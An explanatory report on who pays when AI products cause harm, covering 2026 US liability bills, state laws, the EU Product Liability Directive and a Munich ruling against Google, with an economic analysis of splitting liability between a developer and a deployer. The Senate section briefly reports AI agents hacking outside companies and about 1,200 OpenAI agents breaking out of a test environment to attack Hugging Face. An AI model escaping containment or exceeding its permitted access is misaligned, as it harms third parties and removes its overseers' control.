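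To qualify for this protection, the developer must publish a model card and the model's specification. The model card describes how the developer trained and tested the model and where the model performs badly, and the specification sets out how the model should behave. The developer must also document known failures for the professionals who use the model, and keep all of this up to date. The protection does not cover recklessness, fraud or wilful misconduct.

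The argument for the bill is that a doctor who knows a model's weaknesses can check its answer against the patient in front of them, which the developer cannot do. Doctors also usually have malpractice insurance. But disclosure helps only with known weaknesses. An error too rare for any single doctor to notice could go undisclosed, and the developer would not be liable for it despite being best placed to find it.

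The bill, which Congress has not passed, would shield developers less broadly than its reputation suggests. It would probably cover the developer when a pharmacist asks a model to check a dose. It would not cover the developer when a customer asks the same question on the pharmacy's website, because no professional stands between the model and the customer.

### The Senate push of autumn 2026

Senators returned to liability in autumn 2026 after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites. At a 30 September hearing he chaired on these "rogue" agents, Hawley called AI agents "a product" and argued that people who make one recklessly should be responsible for the damage, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Most other Republicans on the subcommittee put more weight on staying ahead of China.

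Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes separate tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Both would face criminal and civil liability.

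On that description, the bill is harder on developers, who could be liable for something they merely should have known. The day before the hearing, Hawley had described it more evenly, as making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. On either description, the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help someone harmed by a wrong dose.

The Hugging Face incident, which senators discussed most, is also a poor guide to dividing liability. According to 葉, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the agents and was running them itself, so no separate deployer could share the blame.

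Law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that state negligence law and the federal ban on unfair trade practices could already hold AI companies to account, because the common law adapts well to new situations. Criminal hacking law fits less well, since it often requires proof of intent and Congress wrote it for human offenders. Ohm still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, which suggests that injured people may have too much to prove under existing law.

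A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties have no contract with anyone in the AI supply chain, such as a company that another firm's AI agent has hacked. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

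Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating a broader bill with a "duty of care" that differs from the duty in negligence law. The bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty to satisfy a regulator does not by itself let an injured person collect damages, but a developer's failure to satisfy the regulator would be useful evidence in a lawsuit.

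Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing the proposal in mid-September. President Trump suggested he would not sign it, saying the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story.

### State laws and federal override

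States have been more active. In 2025, 38 of them enacted about 100 AI measures, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Few directly address who pays an injured person, but two California laws in force since January 2026 do.

Assembly Bill 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to both the developer and the pharmacy, but each can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the other company was more at fault. The law does not specify how to divide the loss between them. Senate Bill 243 lets people injured by violations of its safety rules for companion chatbots sue the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users. If the operator built its chatbot on another company's model, this law gives the injured person no claim against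 the model's developer.

Colorado's 2024 AI act, in its original form, gave developers and deployers separate duties to protect people from discrimination by AI, but only the state's attorney general could enforce them. Forkast describes a newer proposal, prompted partly by violent crimes in Florida, that would assign liability based on practical control. Under this proposal, a developer could not easily shift responsibility to users if its own design or safety settings had contributed to the harm.

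Congress could override some of these laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI LEAD Act would let states keep stronger protections, but the duty-of-care draft would override state AI laws. An earlier attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

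The effect of a federal override on an injured person depends largely on what it covers. Garcia relied mostly on Florida's ordinary law of negligence and defective products, which is not specific to AI. If Congress displaced only state statutes written for AI, a lawsuit like hers could go ahead. If it also displaced ordinary claims about AI without providing a federal claim, injured people would lose their main way of suing both the developer and the deployer.

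In early October 2026, the newest federal proposals were still drafts or recently introduced bills. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

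## Whom can an injured person sue in the European Union?

From 9 December 2026, an EU directive requires member states to let people injured by a defective AI product sue the company that sold it, without proving that anyone was careless. If the model itself is defective, they can usually sue its developer too, and collect the whole loss from either company. But the directive excludes many kinds of harm, and the EU's highest court has not yet decided whether it covers a model that stays on its developer's computers.

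### The directive and the national laws

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces one from 1985. It applies to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. An assistant that the pharmacy launched in November 2026 therefore generally stays under the old rules, even if it gives a wrong dose in 2027. Each member state must pass its own law to implement the directive, and Article 3 forbids states to make these laws stricter or milder except where the directive allows it.

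Many member states are late in writing the new directive into national law. The law firm Reed Smith found in its survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about August 2026. Another twelve had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. On 1 December, Nicolas told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that the new rules would apply from 9 December. In Austria, no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so injured people in a country that misses the deadline will probably have to rely on older national law until its parliament acts.

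### Which products and which losses

Article 4(1) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software as a product, a point on which English and American law remain unsettled. The directive also contains recitals, which explain its articles. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

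Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the pharmacy builds its assistant on a university's free model, the pharmacy, not the university, is liable for the model's defects under recital 15. A large company that publishes a model's weights for free but earns money by hosting the same model is harder to classify. Under recital 14, posting software in an open repository is not commercial unless it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", and a court would have to decide how closely the release must be connected to the company's hosting business to meet that test.

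Only people can claim, not companies (Article 5), and only for the losses in Article 6:

- Death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm.
- Damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work.
- Destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner also uses the data for work.

The pharmacy's customer could recover medical costs and lost earnings. A family could also claim if an AI agent wiped its photographs, but an architect could not claim for wiped work drawings. Under Recital 24, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves, so a European in Derek Mobley's position, rejected by screening software, would need to sue under some other law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The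 directive would not change that, because the customers have lost only money.

### What makes a model defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. There are no separate tests for manufacturing, design and warnings, unlike in the United States. According to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), it may be enough for the injured person to show how the software behaves and that people could reasonably expect it to behave more safely, without examining the code or showing that a safer version was possible. This helps people injured by models, since nobody designs most of a model's tendencies.

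But the European Law Institute, an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, warns that software errors are largely unavoidable and that the public is not entitled to absolute safety. A fivefold overdose from a medicine assistant is probably a defect. A skin-cancer app that misses one cancer in a thousand is a harder case, and national courts will have to decide whether that error rate makes it defective. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not shield the pharmacy from liability, because under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

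### When the developer is liable as well

Article 8(1) makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable, including for defective components it built in. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it (Article 4(10)), and the pharmacy did both. The model developer is also liable if the model was defective, made the assistant defective, and was integrated "within the manufacturer's control".

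The manufacturer in that phrase is the pharmacy. Under Article 4(5), it controls the integration if it connects the model or agrees to someone else doing so. Under recital 18, merely making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand is not enough. Suppose the maker of a smart pill dispenser leaves its software open, and a customer links it to a chatbot the maker has never heard of. The chatbot is not a component of the dispenser, so the dispenser's maker is not liable for the chatbot's errors. The customer could still sue the chatbot's developer over the chatbot as a product in its own right.

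Control also limits a manufacturer's defences. A manufacturer normally escapes liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market (Article 11(1)(c)). But a manufacturer that can still supply updates remains in control of its product, and Article 11(2) then removes this defence for defects in the software or its updates, and for defects caused by a missing safety update. If the pharmacy tested the model in March and an April update made it confuse units, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that the March version was sound. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform objected that this idea of control ignores how software keeps developing and how much depends on its use (Bertuzzi, 2024, *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*). The objection has some force for a model with thousands of uses,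 but the developer is usually the only company that can correct an update.

The developer can also defend itself by proving that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the model was in its control (Article 11(1)(e)). This defence weakens over time if the developer still runs the model, because each published experiment adds to what the developer could have discovered. Article 18 lets member states drop the defence in some circumstances, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

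A further defence resembles the American component rule, except that the developer must prove it. Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker is not liable if the finished product's defect comes from that product's design or from instructions the component maker received. Suppose the pharmacy orders a custom model that never asks follow-up questions, and the model guesses when a unit is missing. The developer could argue that the instruction caused the defect. It would find it harder to blame the pharmacy if its standard model also guessed, because Article 7(2)(d) requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products on the one in dispute, and businesses routinely connect untidy databases to models.

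If the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU (Article 8(1)(c)). A developer that sells access directly over the internet may have no importer, so the deployer will often be the easiest to sue, as in the United States.

### When a customer changes the model

A company becomes a manufacturer under Article 8(2) if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. Where safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial under Article 4(18) if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

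A company that downloads a general model and trains it to recommend doses might meet both conditions. It would then be liable for the modified model unless it proved that the defect was in a part its modification had not affected (Article 11(1)(g)). The pharmacy is already the manufacturer of its assistant, so it matters more to the pharmacy whether its changes release the developer from liability. Bertuzzi notes that the developer would have to prove that those changes happened outside its control.

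Whether the developer is liable for the customer's overdose may depend on where the pharmacy fine-tuned the model, even if the training and data are the same. If the pharmacy used the developer's own fine-tuning service, the developer authorised the change, and Article 11(2)(d) stops it from arguing that the defect came later. If the pharmacy fine-tuned a downloaded copy, the developer has a better defence because it cannot update that copy, although a licence that lets everyone modify the model might still count as consent.

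### Collecting from one company and recovering from the other

When both companies are liable, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable, so the customer can recover the full amount from either. A third party's fault does not reduce the claim, but the customer's own fault may (Article 13). No contract can limit what the customer may recover (Article 15). The company that pays can then seek recourse from the other under national law (Article 14).

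The customer's choice of defendant can therefore change how much each company pays. In a euro version of the earlier pharmacy example, the loss is €1 million, the developer is 60% responsible, and its liability to the pharmacy is capped at €50,000. If the customer sues the pharmacy, the developer pays €50,000. If the customer sues the developer, the cap does not apply. The developer pays €1 million and recovers €400,000 from the pharmacy, so it bears €600,000, twelve times as much.

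Under Article 12(2), the maker of a finished product cannot seek recourse from the maker of a defective software component if it waived that right by contract and the component maker was a small enterprise when it put the component on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, counting linked companies. An injured person can still sue the small firm directly.

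Bertuzzi suggests that large developers could also put waivers of recourse in their licences, and that these may become standard in the industry. Article 12(2) does not forbid such waivers, so their validity would depend on national contract law. If a waiver is valid, a small deployer could bear the whole cost of a large developer's defect, which is the reverse of the exception's purpose.

### Obtaining evidence and proving the defect

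The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them (Article 10(1)). Once they have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form that people can understand (Article 9). The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. Reed Smith calls the disclosure rule a significant change for countries whose courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure. The pharmacy's customer might use it to obtain the developer's test results on unit conversion.

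A court must presume a defect in any of these situations (Article 10(2)):

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes causation as well (Article 10(3)). Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely (Article 10(4)). The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

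Article 10(4) could matter more for AI than for any other product. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna and one of the European Law Institute paper's main authors, called it a "loose cannon" in Bertuzzi's article because nobody can predict how national courts will apply it. Courts may also apply different tests, since Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", though Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this.

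Each EU country still decides some questions of causation under its own law. For example, a chatbot's wrong advice does harm only if someone follows it, and the European Law Institute notes that each country decides whether that person's decision breaks the chain of causation.

### A model reached through an interface

All of this assumes that the model is a component. A commercial model that the pharmacy downloads almost certainly is one. But if the pharmacy sends each question to the developer's computers, the developer could argue that it supplies a service, and the directive does not cover services as such.

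Recital 13, however, includes "software-as-a-service" as a product, so it is hard to distinguish software that a customer uses remotely from a genuine service. The European Law Institute proposes asking who uses the software under their own authority. Someone who buys a car uses it themselves, while a taxi company uses the car to provide a service to its passenger. For software, the Institute suggests looking at who chose it, who decides when it runs, who supplies the input, and who checks the output.

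None of these tests points to the developer in the pharmacy's case. The pharmacy chose the model, its website calls the model whenever a customer asks, the pharmacy and its customers supply the words and data, and the pharmacy's own check screens the answer. In a similar example from the European Law Institute, a bank is probably using software if it can feed customers' data into a credit-scoring system whenever it chooses, but is probably buying a service if it sends the data to another firm and waits for office hours. The paper is about chatbots and social media for consumers, and does not decide the case of a developer that supplies a business.

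Even if the model is a service, it may be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions (Article 4(3)). The assistant cannot answer anything without the model, and Article 4(4) treats related services as components. The European Law Institute therefore sees no need to distinguish software from services once they form part of a larger product. The developer could still argue that it is not liable under Article 8(1)(b), which covers only the manufacturer of a component, because Article 4(15) lists the "provider of a related service" separately from that manufacturer. A court could reply that whoever produces a component is its manufacturer, whatever form the component takes.

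Finally, the developer could argue that it supplied information, which is not a product. In the *Krone* case of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. For software, the European Law Institute would limit that ruling to information that the software merely displays. A platform only displays information if it shows a user's recipe for a horseradish poultice that mistakenly says to leave it on for eight hours instead of eight minutes. If the platform's AI writes the recipe and gets the time wrong, the software's own function causes the burn, and the same reasoning applies when a model calculates a dose incorrectly.

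The model is probably a component, but only the Court of Justice can settle the point for all member states. The deployer's liability can also depend on how it uses the model. If pharmacy staff used the model behind the counter and told the customer the dose themselves, the pharmacy would be providing a service. Under the European Law Institute's approach, the developer could still be strictly liable for the model, while the pharmacy would be liable only under other national law, such as negligence.

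### How the AI Act affects a claim

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI safety, divides duties along the supply chain. Developers of general models must tell the companies that build on those models what the models can and cannot do. Companies that supply "high-risk" systems have much heavier duties, including managing risks and checking their data. Companies that use those systems must follow the instructions and have people oversee the systems.

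The AI Act does not entitle anyone to compensation, but a breach of it can help an injured person win a product claim. Under Article 7 of the Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety required by law. Where the presumption in Article 10(2)(b) applies, the injured person does not have to prove the defect in other ways. Bertuzzi suggests that a developer that hides a model's limitations from its customers might face this presumption. This is uncertain, because a court would first have to treat the duty to inform as a safety rule against the harm in question. A breach of the Act's copyright rules, for example, would not help someone who took a wrong dose.

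Bertuzzi expects a defect to be much easier to prove in an application than in a model, because the AI Act sets stricter safety duties for the finished system. Claims therefore tend to fall on the company that built the application, even where the model's developer made the original mistake. That company can try to recover the money from the developer, but it can't rely on the presumptions, which exist for injured people.

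European and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). But a later package of amendments delayed a core part of the Act, so companies cannot yet be in breach of that part.

### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have given injured people easier access to evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases let courts presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

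The proposal would not have made anyone strictly liable or set how developers and deployers divide liability. Its absence matters most where the Product Liability Directive does not apply. A patient can still bring a negligence claim against a hospital that carelessly used another company's diagnostic tool, and a business can bring one over records that an AI agent destroyed, if national law allows it. But both must rely on national rules of evidence and proof, which vary, and may find it hard to show what went wrong inside the model.

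Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would blame the manufacturer. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That is a reasonable argument about preventing harm, but the Act provides no compensation to someone who has already suffered it.

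### Google's AI summaries

A German court has held a company directly responsible for what its AI wrote, though the case involved no separate developer. When people searched for a Munich publisher, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". Its AI summary then said the publisher was known for dubious business practices, apparently confusing it with unrelated companies. In May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims about the publisher and a related company, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

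The order was an interim injunction under German reputation law, which does not require fault. It awarded no damages. The claimants could not have relied on the Product Liability Directive, because they were companies and had suffered no injury or property damage. The court found that the AI Act did not help them either, because they could only complain to a regulator under it.

Google argued that it was only showing other people's content, for which search engines have limited liability. LG München I disagreed because the summary drew conclusions that did not appear on any of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court added that the publishers could not have sued the linked websites over statements those sites had never made.

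Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case about cheap perfume imitations, holding that Google had not used the perfume maker's brands as its own advertising. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) considers the rulings compatible because the Berlin summaries stayed close to their sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) sees more conflict and considers Berlin's approach a better fit for AI-assisted search. Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

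If a separate developer had supplied the model, some of the Munich court's reasons would apply to the developer and others to the company using the model. Suppose a consumer-advice website produced the same summaries with a rented model. The website would have introduced the AI and offered it to readers, and it could have compared each summary with the linked pages, but only the developer could have changed the model's algorithms. The website would probably be directly responsible, since readers would take the summary as the website's answer. German law can also allow claims against someone who knowingly contributes to such a violation and has the legal power to prevent it, so the publishers might have a claim against the developer too, particularly if it ignored their complaint.

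## Which way of dividing liability makes both companies invest in safety?

American and European law often let an injured person sue both the developer and the deployer, but they divide the cost between the two companies differently. This division matters for safety because a company has less reason to prevent accidents when it expects someone else to pay for them.

Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, usually with examples such as drivers and cyclists. They look for the rule that minimizes the total of spending on precautions and expected losses from accidents. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $100,000. By this measure, a company can spend too much on safety as well as too little. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, accepts that people also care whether a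 wrongdoer compensates the victim, but mostly leaves fairness out to keep the analysis simple.

### One loss and two precautions

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the pharmacy's AI assistant gives someone a dangerous dose, causing a loss of $1 million. The developer can cut that chance by 4 percentage points by testing how its model converts units, which costs $10,000. The pharmacy can cut it by 3 points by checking volumes as well as milligrams, which costs $16,000. Suppose also that the customer always collects in full and that both companies can pay whatever they owe, since a company close to bankruptcy has less to lose.

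If neither company acts, the expected loss is 100. If only the developer acts, the total cost is 70, with 60 in expected losses and 10 for testing. If only the pharmacy acts, the total is 86. If both act, the chance falls to 3% and the total is 56, the lowest of the four.

But neither company is trying to minimise the total. Each compares the cost of its own precaution with the amount that the precaution saves it in liability:

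| Who pays for the accident | Developer saves by acting (cost 10) | Pharmacy saves by acting (cost 16) | Who acts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 40 | 0 | Developer | 70 |
| Pharmacy alone | 0 | 30 | Pharmacy | 86 |
| Half each | 20 | 15 | Developer | 70 |
| Developer 40%, pharmacy 60% | 16 | 18 | Both | 56 |

An equal split is no better here than making the developer pay for everything, because the pharmacy would have to spend 16 to save 15. With these numbers, both companies take precautions if the developer's share is between 25% and about 47%. A court or legislature would need to know the cost and effect of both precautions to find that range.

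### The cheapest cost avoider

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) suggest a simpler approach that puts the cost of accidents on the party that can avoid them most cheaply. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider. In the example it is the developer, which pays 2.5 for each point of risk it removes, while the pharmacy pays more than 5.

Making the developer pay for everything gives a total of 70, which is 14 more than necessary, because the pharmacy then has no reason to add its check. Shavell argues that the idea of a cheapest cost avoider fits only accidents that either party could prevent completely on its own. If one party can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10, and the other can prevent it by spending 20, only the first should act. Shavell thinks that in most real situations both parties should take at least some precautions.

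For AI products, the answer depends on how much the two companies' precautions overlap. If the developer's testing already removes every error that the pharmacy's check can catch, the check costs 16 and prevents no additional errors. If the check also catches mistakes in the pharmacy's own database, both precautions are worth having.

Calabresi and Melamed also say that when nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should fall on whichever party can most easily correct a wrong allocation by bargaining with the other. This probably favours putting the cost on the developer. It already has a contract with every customer and could offer a discount to those that run a check, while one pharmacy is unlikely to persuade the developer to change its model.

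Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) apply this reasoning to AI supply chains in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They would put liability on the party best placed to reduce harm cheaply, but warn that if several parties can reduce harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in safety. A party that faces some liability may also invest too little. Under the equal split, the pharmacy does nothing to reduce harm even though it pays half of every loss.

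### When no fixed split works

Now suppose the developer's testing costs 25 instead of 10. It is still best for both companies to act, because the total cost is 71, compared with 85 if only the developer acts, 86 if only the pharmacy does, and 100 if neither does.

The developer will now act only if it bears at least 62.5% of the loss, because its precaution costs 25 and saves 40. The pharmacy still needs to bear at least 53.3%. Those shares add up to almost 116%, so no division of a single loss can make both companies act. If the developer's share is between about 47% and 62.5%, neither company acts. The equal split falls in that range and now gives the worst possible total, 100.

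*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyses the general problem economists call free riding. When several people work together and divide the result, each does all of their own work but receives only part of the benefit it produces. Companies that share a loss have the same problem, because each pays for all of its own precautions but saves only part of the loss those precautions prevent.

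Border's lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* give two of the assumptions behind this result. Only the joint outcome is observable, so payments cannot depend on what each person did, and the shares must add up to exactly the whole. If effort can also vary smoothly, no way of sharing gets the right amount of effort from everyone. For example, a company that bears half of a loss stops spending on safety once the next dollar would prevent less than two dollars of losses. To stop at the right point, each company would have to bear the whole loss. The 40/60 split worked in the first example only because each precaution was all or nothing and the developer's was cheap.

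Holmstrom's solution is to drop the requirement that the shares add up to the loss. Each company could pay the full 1,000 after an accident, with half the money going to the customer and half to the state. The developer would then spend 25 to save 40, the pharmacy would spend 16 to save 30, and both would act. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that such schemes do not generally work when the parties are risk averse, meaning that they would pay extra to avoid uncertainty. The companies would also expect to pay 60 a year for accidents that cause losses of 30, which would make the assistant too expensive, and they would gain by secretly paying the customer somewhat more than 1,000 to stay out of court.

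### Making the developer pay only if it was careless

Courts can avoid the problem without making each company pay for the whole loss, because they can consider what each company did as well as the accident. For example, a court could make the developer pay for the whole loss if it skipped the testing, and make the pharmacy pay for it otherwise.

If the developer spends 25 on testing, it owes nothing. If it skips testing, it can expect to pay 70 when the pharmacy runs its check and 100 when the pharmacy does not, so it will test whatever the pharmacy does. The pharmacy can work this out, so it expects to bear any remaining loss, which is 60 without its check. With the check, it pays 30 in expected losses and 16 for the check, or 46 in all, so it runs the check. The two companies' combined expected cost is 71, which no fixed split of liability could achieve.

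Each company now has as much reason to take care as if it bore the whole loss, even though only one of them will pay. The developer would owe the full loss if it fell short of the required care, and the pharmacy bears any loss the developer doesn't owe.

The opposite rule works too. If the pharmacy pays when it skipped its check and the developer pays otherwise, the pharmacy spends 16 to avoid an expected bill of at least 60. The developer then does the testing because it cuts its costs from 70 to 55. The total is again 71, but the developer bears 55 of it instead of 25.

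Shavell explains both rules using an injurer and a victim, who bears any loss the injurer does not have to pay for. In the pharmacy example, the company that pays "otherwise" takes the victim's place, and the injured customer is compensated either way. He credits John Brown with the first formal proof, in 1973, that rules of this kind lead both sides to take the right amount of care.

Under ordinary negligence law, each company would be liable only if it had been careless. Both would still take care, but if an accident happened anyway, the customer would get no compensation. Dividing damages between careless companies by degree of fault would not change this, because a careful company would owe nothing.

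The law on car parts is closer to the first rule. The car maker bears the loss unless it can recover the money from a supplier whose part was defective, and deciding whether a part was defective is often close to deciding whether the supplier was careless.

The companies could also share the losses that occur even when both are careful. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) report in *Sharing Residual Liability* that sharing losses generally weakens the incentive to take care, but need not do so if only careful parties share. Suppose that if only one company is careless, it pays for everything, and if both are careful, each pays half. The developer's cost is then 40 if it does the testing and 70 if it does not. The pharmacy's is 31 with its check and 60 without it. Both companies therefore take care, and neither bears the whole remaining loss. But a court would have to judge the conduct of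 both companies after every accident.

### What a court must know

To apply the first rule, a court needs to know the size of the loss, whether the developer did the testing, and whether it should have. The last is the hardest to determine. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected losses it would prevent. The developer's testing costs 25 and prevents expected losses of 40, so skipping it would be negligent by that test.

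Shavell points out that what one party should do usually depends on what the other can do. If a cheap check by the pharmacy would catch every unit error, the developer's testing might not be worth 25. So a court judging only the developer's conduct must still consider the pharmacy's options. The rule's advantage is that the court need not find out what the pharmacy actually did.

A court can raise total costs by requiring too little precaution or too much. If it wrongly believes that the testing costs 45, it will excuse the developer for skipping it. The developer will then skip it, leaving only the pharmacy to act, at a total cost of 86. If the court instead requires a precaution that costs 60 and prevents only 40 in losses, the developer will take it anyway, because it would otherwise expect to pay 70. Shavell thinks that in practice courts weigh risks against burdens roughly, guided by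 a sense of fairness, rather than calculating sums like these, and that their results are often similar to those the calculation would give.

Courts also cannot observe every precaution, such as how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, to use Shavell's example. Someone who is liable only for carelessness that courts can detect has no legal reason to take precautions that courts cannot observe, while someone who bears the remaining loss has a reason to take every precaution.

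The remaining loss should therefore fall on the company whose hidden precautions matter more. For the pharmacy's assistant, this supports the second rule, because a court can easily find out whether the pharmacy switched off its check but would struggle to judge the developer's thousands of choices about training data and tests. The argument is weaker when the deployer also makes important choices that are hard to see, such as how attentively its staff read complaints.

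### What the companies could agree between themselves

These calculations all assume that the companies only respond to the liability rule, but they could also pay each other to be careful. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) shows how much such payments can achieve, using the example of a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a neighbouring farmer's crops.

Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer costs $3 in damages. If the cattle-raiser is not liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, so keeping it means giving up $3. Keeping the steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 either way, so when bargaining is free, the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

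The same reasoning applies when the developer's testing costs 25:

- If the developer alone is liable, it does the testing anyway. The pharmacy's check would save the developer another 30 and cost the pharmacy 16, so both gain if the developer pays the pharmacy, say, 20 to run it.
- If the pharmacy alone is liable, it runs its check anyway. The developer's testing would save the pharmacy 40, so both gain if the pharmacy pays the developer, say, 30 to do it.
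- If each is liable for half, neither acts at first and each expects to lose 50. If both promise to act, the developer's cost falls to 40 and the pharmacy's to 31, even without a payment between them.

In every case the total falls to 71, but each company must be able to check what the other does and enforce the agreement. Under the equal split, a developer that secretly skipped the testing would cut its cost from 40 to 35, provided the pharmacy kept its promise. A pharmacy that skipped its check would save 1. If both skip, the total returns to 100.

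### Why such contracts often fail

Coase called bargaining that costs nothing "a very unrealistic assumption". Companies have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side complies. They will do so only if the gain exceeds these costs. In the first example, where only the developer is liable, a contract requiring the pharmacy to do its check would save $14,000 a year. Legal fees and inspections could easily cost more.

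Hidden effort is a more basic obstacle. Holmstrom (1979) explains that parties cannot write a contract on actions they cannot observe. They can pay for monitoring, but complete monitoring is usually impossible or too expensive. The pharmacy can ask for a report on the developer's tests but may still not learn whether the developer chose easy questions, and the developer cannot tell whether pharmacy staff read the check's warnings. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest that audits and certification can help because they are expensive to fake.

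Competition between developers also does less to encourage safety when customers cannot see how much effort each developer makes. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) considers restaurants that are not liable for food poisoning. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen more thoroughly cannot charge more for its meals, so none has a reason to. Pharmacies that cannot tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one will not pay extra for testing.

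Most customers also buy access on the developer's standard terms, which they can only accept or refuse. Terms that suit the average customer might be wrong for a pharmacy, where a mistake can put someone in hospital. A developer could negotiate special terms with a large hospital group, but it is unlikely to do so for a single pharmacy.

Unequal bargaining power does less harm than it may appear to if both sides are well informed. Even a very powerful developer should agree to do testing that costs 25 and saves its customers 40, because it can raise its price by more than 25. But if customers do not understand the risk, the developer can use its standard terms to pass liability to them without doing the testing or lowering its price. If the law puts the whole loss on the developer and the contract moves it to the pharmacy, the pharmacy is again the only company with a reason to invest in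 safety.

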